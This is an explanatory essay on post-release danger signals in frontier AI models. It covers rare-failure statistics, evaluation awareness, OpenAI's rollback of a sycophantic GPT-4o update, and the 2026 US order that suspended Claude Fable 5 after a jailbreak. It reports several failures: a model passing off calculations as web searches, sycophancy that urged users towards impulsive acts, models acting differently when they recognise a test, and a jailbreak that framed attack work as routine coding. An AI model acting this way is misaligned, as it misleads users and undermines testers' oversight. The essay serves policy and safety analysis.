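# What should happen when an AI model passes every required safety test and later shows danger

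## Why a model can pass every required test and still be dangerous

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Before releasing one, a developer runs pre-deployment evaluations, which test what the model can do, what it tends to do and what a determined user can make it do. Some of these are required evaluations, meaning that a law, a code of practice or the developer's own policy makes them a condition of release. After release, the developer collects further evidence about how the model behaves and what users do with it, which is called post-deployment monitoring. Sometimes this produces a signal, meaning evidence that suggests a danger but doesn't yet establish it. Somebody then has to decide, usually before the evidence is complete, whether to leave the model alone, restrict it or take it off the market.

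Safety tests can miss a fault in a model. GPT-5.1, one of the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and presented the sum to the user as a web search. The tests OpenAI ran at the time missed this. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that this "calculator hacking" was the only new kind of misaligned behaviour found in about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of the GPT-5 series, and that a test built from real conversations would have caught it before launch. Misdescribing a sum does little damage, but tests can miss more dangerous things in the same way, such as a model's skill at breaking into computer networks.

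### Who requires the tests, and what they measure

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and leaves many of the details to a Code of Practice. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance on generative AI. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), both the Code and the NIST guidance rely on evaluations as a main way of analysing a model and call for independent outside assessors under certain conditions.

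Companies also set their own rules. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety policy that ties decisions about release, safeguards and monitoring to risk thresholds. The companies use evaluations to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. If a result understates the risk, the model goes on sale without the protection that a correct result would have triggered.

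The tests fall into three main kinds. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, for instance whether it can guide someone through making a chemical weapon. Propensity evaluations measure how it tends to behave when nobody is asking for anything harmful, such as whether it deceives the user or seeks powers it does not need. Safeguard tests examine the measures that limit dangerous use or behaviour, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, or checking who holds an account. Testers attack these safeguards with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. A jailbreak is narrow if it unlocks one specific behaviour and universal if it unlocks a whole class.

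Capability tests and safeguard tests need different versions of the same model. A refusal hides ability, so a capability test works best on a version that refuses nothing, while a safeguard test needs the model as the public will meet it. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that companies rarely reported both. They set out what each combination of results would imply. (The "weights" in the table are the numbers that make up a trained model; anyone who has them can run and alter it.)

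| | Model reliably refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests find no dangerous capability** | Probably safe to release, even with public weights | Possibly safe to release, but safeguards need work before a stronger model comes |
| **Tests find a dangerous capability** | Possibly safe behind a controlled interface, with the weights kept secret | Unfit for any release until safeguards improve |

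Every verdict in the table rests on a lower bound for danger, because testers cannot always draw out everything a model can do and new jailbreaks keep appearing. Bowen and colleagues therefore treat a good result on either test as the least danger consistent with what the testers tried. A capability test can show that an ability exists, but when testers find nothing, it shows only that they did not find the ability with the methods and time they had. Ziosi and colleagues add that capability is not the same as risk, because how much harm follows also depends on who uses the model, with what tools, and against what defences.

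### What a clean run of tests proves

The simplest reason safety tests are incomplete is that they cover far fewer queries than a model answers in use. Evaluation sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic.

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of conversations, and a tester runs *n* independent conversations. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true failure rate were higher, the tester would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Statisticians therefore use 3/*n* as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures,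 and call this the rule of three. Drug safety specialists apply it to side effects that never appeared in a trial because, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, a drug may still cause a side effect that no patient in the trial had.

After ten thousand clean conversations, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 3 in 10,000. Across 500 million conversations a week, that is up to 150,000 failures a week. The true number may be zero, but the tester cannot tell from a test of that size. To lower the upper limit to one failure a week, the tester would need 1.5 billion clean conversations, which is three weeks of the service's entire traffic.

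Even 150,000 failures may be tolerable if they are only clumsy answers, but one failure is too many if it gives someone working instructions for a nerve agent. Rare failures also become likely over many attempts. If each of 100,000 independent attempts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

Developers can use a small sample to estimate the risk of failures too rare to appear in it. A model that refuses a query once may still answer it on the thousandth try, so Jones and colleagues measured the probability that each test query produces the harmful output. The highest of these probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows, which allowed them to extrapolate. When they used samples of 900 queries to forecast the worst query among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This is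 more informative than counting failures and finding none, but a factor of ten is a large margin of error when deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI instead replays recent conversations from real users, deletes the old model's last answer and has the new model write a new one. Even with that much material, OpenAI does not expect to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

### Test conditions and real conditions

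The bound from the rule of three is also too optimistic, because the rule's assumptions rarely hold. It assumes that the trials are independent, but a hundred variants of one prompt provide much less evidence than a hundred independent trials. It also assumes that the grader spots every failure; if the grader misses half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Most importantly, it assumes that test prompts resemble real use. Developers usually write test prompts by hand, generate them, or pick them because earlier models failed on them, so the failure rate on these prompts may be far above or far below the rate in ordinary use.

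OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations avoids most of that problem, but it still went wrong once. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur in a later model, GPT-5.4. The median error across OpenAI's forecasts was a factor of 1.5, but for calculator hacking they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later counted 35.2, about 21 times as many. The main difference between the simulation and actual use was the environment in which the model produced its answers, including the tools it could call.

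At the simulated rate of 1.7 per 100,000, a tester who ran 10,000 simulated responses would have had an 84% chance of seeing no calculator hacking. By the rule of three, a tester who saw none would have put the upper bound at 30 per 100,000, which was below the real rate. More test runs in the same faulty environment would have made things worse by moving the bound closer to the simulated rate and further from the real one.

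Ziosi and colleagues note that in capability tests, evaluators often give a model less computing time, fewer attempts and weaker tools than later users will have, and small changes in prompting can change the score a lot. Outside assessors may also see only the model's inputs and outputs, which seems to make them miss risks that deeper access would reveal. Most assessments cover one model on its own, though deployed models increasingly work alongside people, software and other models.

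Better testing takes time, and evaluators now have less of it. In Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (July 2026), Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said that independent evaluators used to get about five weeks with a model before its release and now get as little as five days. This is one evaluator's account, and other firms may get more time. Five days is far better suited to running automated question sets than to the slower work of building good tools around a model or recruiting experts to try to misuse it.

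Required tests can also miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. Developers can get ideas from databases of past AI incidents, but Ziosi and colleagues observe that many of these rely on voluntary reports and so are skewed towards incidents that drew public attention. Some harms also arise only when other companies build the model into their products, well after the developer has finished testing. More money or a larger sample does not help much, because a tester with a million conversations still has to know what to look for or have some way of noticing the unexpected. OpenAI tried to detect unexpected faults with an automated audit, which caught one new fault in retrospect. That result is encouraging but weak evidence that the audit would catch the next one.

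### Models that recognise a test

All of the above would apply to testing a bridge or a drug. Language models add another difficulty because they can often distinguish a test from real use and may behave differently as a result.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. It gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked questions about each, such as whether the exchange served a practical task or an assessment. Each model was scored on up to five questions, chosen from a pool of 20 to best bring out its ability to recognise tests. The score, called AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google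 families the newest model scored highest. Developers have since released stronger models, which are even better at recognising tests if the trend has continued.

These figures measure what models can do when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, which assumes that the models answer honestly. Nobody has tested that assumption.

A model may suspect it is being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six models with public weights, all much smaller than frontier models. Each had an internal pattern that separated test prompts from real ones better than chance. The researchers then collected 3,000 answers per model to questions from an honesty test and had another model look for any sign that the writer knew it was being tested. At least 93.9% of each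 model's answers showed no sign, and the internal pattern was a poor guide to which answers did. A developer who searches a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested will therefore miss much of the recognition. When such remarks are common, they can be reason enough to withhold a verdict. The paper cites an outside evaluator who declined to give one on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being evaluated.

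Recognising a test can change how a model behaves, so the results may not show how it would behave in actual use. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered the internal patterns linked to recognising a test, and the models' safety-relevant behaviour changed as a result. A model may behave better because it thinks it is being tested, or worse because it thinks it is in a simulation where its actions have no consequences.

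Models are less likely to recognise a test when it uses realistic material. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 labelled real traffic as test-like 5.4% of the time and OpenAI's replayed conversations 5.1% of the time, compared with almost 100% for traditional test sets. Replayed traffic is good for finding common faults, but few ordinary users ask for help with a pathogen. Testers therefore still have to construct situations to test for the gravest misuse, and models can recognise these more easily.

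### What changes after release

Even a perfect evaluation would measure only what the model could do on the day of the test. Users then connect it to search engines, code and other software, wrap it in programs that let it plan and retry, and leave it running for longer than any evaluator did. Each of these changes can increase what the model achieves without altering its weights.

Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples, and several developers sell it as a service. They usually screen the examples that customers upload, but Bowen and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers got harmful examples past the screening and restored behaviour that the safeguards had suppressed. When they wrote their review in early 2025, Google let customers fine-tune two Gemini 1.5 models with no restriction on the data, which they thought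 made removing the safeguards trivial. When a model's weights are public, no one screens the examples. The capability test results matter most for those models, because any competent user can remove the safeguards that were tested.

### Three kinds of discovery

A deployment correction is any change to a model's availability or behaviour made in response to danger that appears after release. The right correction depends on which kind of test was wrong.

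The developer may have missed a capability. A single verified demonstration can establish this, because a model that has found and exploited a serious flaw in well-defended software once is able to do so. The discovery calls into question the safeguards as well as the test score, since the developer chose them for a weaker model. In the table, the model moves from the upper row to the lower. If it was also lax about refusing, it now falls in the cell where Bowen and colleagues would allow no release. Blocking the prompt that revealed the capability does very little to fix this.

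A missed tendency to misbehave, by contrast, harms people who asked for nothing wrong, so account checks and filters for malicious requests mostly don't help. Almost any model will give a bad answer if sampled often enough, so a single one proves little compared with the rate of bad answers and whether it has risen. The usual remedy is to retrain the model or roll back to an earlier version. OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update in April 2025. A model in the table's safest cell could still mislead its users every day, because the table doesn't cover this kind of discovery.

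When a safeguard fails, the developer may already have known about the dangerous ability and released the model because the safeguard seemed to work. The seriousness of the failure then depends on what the model can do and how broadly the safeguard can be bypassed. A narrow jailbreak on a model with no dangerous capability can wait for the next update, but a universal jailbreak on a model that can help build weapons removes the justification for releasing it. The developer may be able to fix the problem without changing the model, by adding a filter or tightening limits on access, but a patch that stops the known jailbreak doesn't show that other attacks will fail.

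A first report rarely makes clear which of these has happened. If a user shows that a model wrote working malware, the model may have an ability that the tests missed, the user may have found a jailbreak to an ability the tests had already found, or the model may have produced the code in response to an innocent question. To find out, investigators can give the same task to the version that never refuses and compare the result with the pre-release capability scores. They can then send the request to the public version without the user's special wording, and finally replay the conversation a few thousand times to see how often the same thing happens.

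## OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update, April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made it flatter users and agree with them far too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's tests had missed this tendency, and the company withdrew the update within days. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". More seriously, the model also fuelled users' anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

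### The checks before launch

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch, describes how the company reviewed updates at the time.

| Check | What it covered | Role in the decision | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat and personality, on fixed sets of questions | Estimate of usefulness | Generally good |
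| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers about suicide and health | Could block a launch | Among the best of the candidates |
| Hallucination and deception tests | False statements and misleading behaviour | Mostly tracked progress | Not reported |
| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model felt in hands-on use | A judgement to weigh | "Slightly off", according to some testers |
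| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | A result to weigh | Users liked it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but the company had not made their work part of the launch process. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. A test was also feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

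Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, describe how OpenAI chose the update. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. Users preferred the answers from a candidate called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and said it felt off.

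The two accounts differ on how specific that warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The difference matters because a vague concern is easy to overrule, but somebody could have tested a specific claim such as "this model flatters people" before launch. OpenAI released the update because users in the A/B test had responded positively, and later described this as "the wrong call".

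### Rollout and rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Complaints started right away. Staff monitored usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts in front of every conversation. A developer can change these quickly, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that they have less effect than further training.

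On Monday 28 April OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Fortune reported that on Tuesday the chief executive, Sam Altman, said the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped it would be complete for paying users later that day.

OpenAI could easily roll back the update because it still had an earlier version and ran the service itself, so it could switch every user without any action on their part. The update was also too new for many people to have built habits around it. If OpenAI had published the model's weights, it could not have taken back the copies people had already downloaded.

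The version OpenAI restored had the same fault, though apparently to a lesser degree. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, this was a late March release called GG, and OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates made the model too sycophantic, which included GG. OpenAI described GG as more balanced, which may well be true, but it had no launch test for sycophancy to confirm this.

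The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Three of those people died. By November 2025, OpenAI was facing five wrongful-death lawsuits. HH was in use for only a few days, so it is unlikely to account for most of these cases.

### Several good changes and one bad result

To train an update, OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with several reward signals and adjusts the model to favour answers that score well. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data.

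Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The user ratings probably made this worse, since people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had likewise blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI did not back it with an experiment that removed one change at a time.

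If this account is right, it also explains why the A/B test helped so little. Training had pushed the model towards answers that users like, and the A/B test then measured whether users liked the model, so a flattering model would probably do well. The good result was evidence that people would use the update, but not that it was free of sycophancy. The expert testers were at least judging the model by a different standard.

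### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

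OpenAI reported results from sycophancy tests within months, when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. The new default model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. This is a sensible way to reduce sycophancy, but a model trained this way can learn to score well without becoming less sycophantic, so tests by outsiders are more convincing.

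OpenAI also made some progress on its other promises. Later that August it announced a small change to make GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, reproduces the notice. In October OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. By September 2026, models of GPT-6 Astra's class had to pass alignment evaluations before OpenAI's own staff could use them, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI introduced this requirement mainly because of the model's hacking ability, but it means that bad behaviour can now block a release.

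The promise about qualitative warnings is much harder to check from outside, because a launch that testers stop may leave no public trace. Commercial pressure also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. HH had won its A/B test partly on how many users came back each day.

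### Later tests of sycophancy

Outside tests support OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 was less sycophantic. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that ran 20-turn conversations with simulated users and rated how intense the sycophancy was, with a maximum score of 3. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o averaged 1.66 and GPT-5 averaged 0.78.

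Newer models still give in to pressure from users. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) built *FIGS*, a test in which a simulated user sends five messages, pushing for a preferred answer and adapting to the replies. Eight leading models failed between 26% and 64% of the 390 sycophancy scenarios, and GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4%. The scenarios are deliberately difficult, so these are not failure rates in ordinary use. In 94% of the failures, the model gave in only after its first reply, so a single-question test would have missed nearly all of them.

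Reducing sycophancy can also make a model's responses cold. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first, its sycophancy failures fell to 3.1%. But it ignored or misrepresented what users had told it about their feelings and circumstances in 15.5% of a separate set of scenarios, up from 0.9%. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth reduced sycophancy failures to 8.2% without this side effect, though the researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules.

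A developer also has to test the product that people use. Klem and Peters put the same prompts to four models through their consumer apps and through the programming interfaces that researchers normally use. The apps were generally more sycophantic, although on one measure DeepSeek's app was much less sycophantic than its programming interface. Results also depend on the choice of test. One benchmark ranked Gemini the most sycophantic of a group of models, and another ranked it the least. If a rule required only "a sycophancy test", developers could choose one on which their model does well.

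### Retiring GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers, even though it had just found in its own test that GPT-4o was nearly three times as sycophantic as GPT-5.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, often as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Many users also resented having no choice, and Lai argues that this resentment helped turn private grievances into a collective protest about users' rights.

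The final retirement came on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models offered the warmth and creative help that users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not mention sycophancy. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so 0.1% could still mean several hundred thousand people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that some of them protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold.

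For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. In 37% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, the reason was trust in it or an ongoing relationship with it, and in 28% it was that nothing else was an adequate replacement. Wu's posts came from 6,270 accounts and Lai's from only 381, all using a protest hashtag, so we can learn from them why the protesters objected but not how common their view was.

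Users' attachment to a model makes it harder to withdraw and may itself be a sign of danger. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. But the users who protested GPT-4o's removal were in real distress, and some had built their work around the model, which by August 2025 had been the default for 451 days. Longer notice and a usable replacement would have reduced the harm, but a developer may not have time for either when the danger is urgent.

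### Should the testers' unease have stopped the launch?

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that OpenAI's biggest miss was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its testers' vibe checks. This mistake is easier to see in hindsight. Letting any tester's unease stop a launch would sometimes block a good update, and OpenAI gave no figure for how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well.

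The number of false alarms depends heavily on how many objections the rule requires. Suppose, for illustration, that ten testers judge each update independently, and that each objects to 5% of sound updates and 30% of sycophantic ones. If one objection is enough to stop an update, the rule would stop about 40% of sound updates (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and about 97% of sycophantic ones (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If the rule requires two objections, it would stop about 9% of sound updates and 85% of sycophantic ones.

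OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. Even if all five had been sound, the one-objection rule would have stopped about two of them, and the two-objection rule would have stopped about one every two years. Real testers talk to each other, so their objections are not independent, and a second objection adds less information than this calculation assumes.

A false alarm also does fairly little harm if it only delays the launch while somebody tests the specific worry. Nobody depends on an unreleased update, and OpenAI had other candidates besides HH. Launching risked exposing a service with 500 million weekly users to a fault that none of the tests measured, so the good scores were no evidence against the testers' concern. The testers' unease was therefore enough to justify a delay and a sycophancy test, though not to declare the model unsafe.

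Even a strict rule might not have prevented GG's release a month earlier. Neither OpenAI nor the Times mentions any objection from testers to that version, although Altman later included it among the sycophantic ones. Testers who compare each update with the previous one may not notice a model gradually becoming more flattering, so they would also need to compare the update with a much older version.

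## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline, June 2026

On 12 June 2026, fourteen months after OpenAI chose to withdraw its GPT-4o update, the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by shutting both down worldwide, three days after releasing them. Officials acted after researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak of Fable 5. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

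### The tests before release

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos-class models can find unknown software flaws and combine them into complete attacks, so Anthropic offered the first one only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. This programme, Project Glasswing, began in April 2026 with 12 companies. In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and Fable 5, with much stronger safeguards, to the public.

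The most important of these safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the main model when a request or answer appears to involve a dangerous cybersecurity task. The user then gets an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Classifiers miss some dangerous requests and block some harmless ones. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this "safety margin" was much larger than in any earlier launch.

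In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic's own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government did not object. In *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times report published by The Irish Times, people close to the matter said that agencies within the Commerce Department, which later issued the order, had tested Fable 5 and approved it for launch. Any such approval was informal, because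 the president's executive order of 2 June had set up only voluntary reviews.

These tests had never shown that Fable 5 was free of narrow jailbreaks, so the Amazon finding didn't contradict them. Anthropic had said at launch that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually. The finding revealed that Anthropic and the government had not agreed beforehand on what to do about a narrow jailbreak.

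### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, sells access to its models and was among the first Glasswing partners. Amazon's researchers found that they could get Fable 5 to do some security work it was meant to refuse by presenting the work as routine coding. It isn't clear why they were testing the model, but *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

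Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak before it told the government. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model. At least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

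An official said the administration spent hours early Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. But a source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed government approval to give either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everybody by about 10 p.m. It could act that quickly because it ran the service itself, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

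### The case for acting at once

Anthropic itself had supplied much of the evidence that Mythos-class models were dangerous. According to The Hacker News, the company's red team had found a week earlier that such a model could turn newly published software flaws into working attack code within hours, sometimes minutes. One person with no special expertise could work through a month of security patches in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars. Only safeguards kept the public from using this ability, so evidence that the safeguards could fail was also evidence against the decision to release the model.

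David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, gave the government's account on X the next day. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had reported the jailbreak, and that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the government then reluctantly imposed the controls. Tom's Hardware reports that Sacks wanted the controls lifted once Anthropic had patched the flaw. A source familiar with the government's thinking called Anthropic overconfident and told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the jailbreak or paused access.

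Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the most persuasive version of the government's reasoning, which was to stop the possible export first and judge the technical merits later. A suspension can end within weeks, but nobody can recall attack code after it has spread. On Friday afternoon, officials could not be sure whether Amazon had found an isolated gap or the first sign of a much wider one. They also had reason to discount Anthropic's assurances, because the company stood to lose money by withdrawing the model.

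This reasoning supports a pause better than it supports the deadline. Security experts told the Financial Times that fixing this kind of flaw would take weeks, and Anthropic needed more than two. It had 90 minutes to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, which was only enough time to withdraw it. Temporarily widening the safety margin might have been a middle course, though it would have caused many more refusals, and it is unclear how fast Anthropic could have done it.

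### The case against a recall

Anthropic replied that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything. Its premise that every model can be jailbroken is sound. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, told the Financial Times that nobody can fully fix jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt.

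However, officials described a narrower rule than the one Anthropic criticized. They said they wanted a fix or a pause when a credible partner reported a jailbreak of a model with Mythos-level abilities, and one official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached that level. Such a rule would not have affected most models in June 2026, but it would cover more as other developers caught up. By then, if it really applied to every jailbreak, however trivial, Anthropic's objection would hold for all frontier models.

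Anthropic also objected to how the government reached its decision. The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a single narrow jailbreak, and that the letter did not specify the national security concern. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Amodei had called for such a power in an essay that month.

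Security specialists mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion, because the researchers had asked for the kind of help that defenders need every day. Her view calls for some caution, since Anthropic had given her the report. But the Wall Street Journal's Amrith Ramkumar said in a PBS interview reported by Sy and Hudgins that many other cybersecurity experts who had seen the report also thought the government had overreacted. Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, was more guarded. He wrote in *Thought for the week* that outsiders could not judge with certainty how severe the problem was, though he did not expect it to be significant based on what was public.

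The shutdown also did harm. Companies using the models to find flaws in their systems lost access overnight. Toner pointed out that the order cut off allied governments just when they were supposed to be using the models for defence, and shut out the UK AI Security Institute, which had helped test the safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, noted that export controls could even bar some of the foreign researchers at Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

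### Could other models do the same?

Much of the dispute was about how much danger the jailbreak added, meaning how much more attackers could do with the jailbroken model than they already could with other tools. If anyone can get the same help from a weaker model, withdrawing the stronger one does not make people safer.

Anthropic tested this by giving the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. It found that many weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned. All eight other models Anthropic listed, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do that too. Moussouris said the researchers needed a manual process to turn the model's output into scripts (Fortune, 2026), so Fable 5 may have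 done only part of the work.

This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report added little or no danger. It is weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, because the tasks were too easy to show differences between the models. If Haiku 4.5 can solve a problem, Fable 5 solving it doesn't show how much of Fable 5's greater skill the jailbreak unlocked. Anthropic said the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the results in its announcement cover only the flaws that Amazon used.

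A better experiment would use harder problems. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, proposed taking real, unpatched code with a flaw that Mythos had found and exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Somebody who did not know where the flaw was would try to exploit the code with the jailbroken Fable 5, and others would try with the weaker models. If Fable 5 did no better, the jailbreak would have added nothing that mattered, at least on those problems. If it did better, the government's alarm would look much more reasonable.

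The choice of baseline also matters, because not every attacker can already get help from a weaker model that itself needs a difficult jailbreak. Anthropic addressed this by saying that the other models could find the flaws without any bypass. A count of solved tasks also leaves out speed and cost, which were central to Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos.

Even a perfect comparison between models would not show that the existing level of danger is acceptable. Danny Jenkins, head of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less potent Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration. If several models can do the same dangerous thing, each developer can truthfully say that its own model adds no danger. The comparison is a reason to treat similar models alike, which could mean restricting all of them.

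### Reports of a second motive

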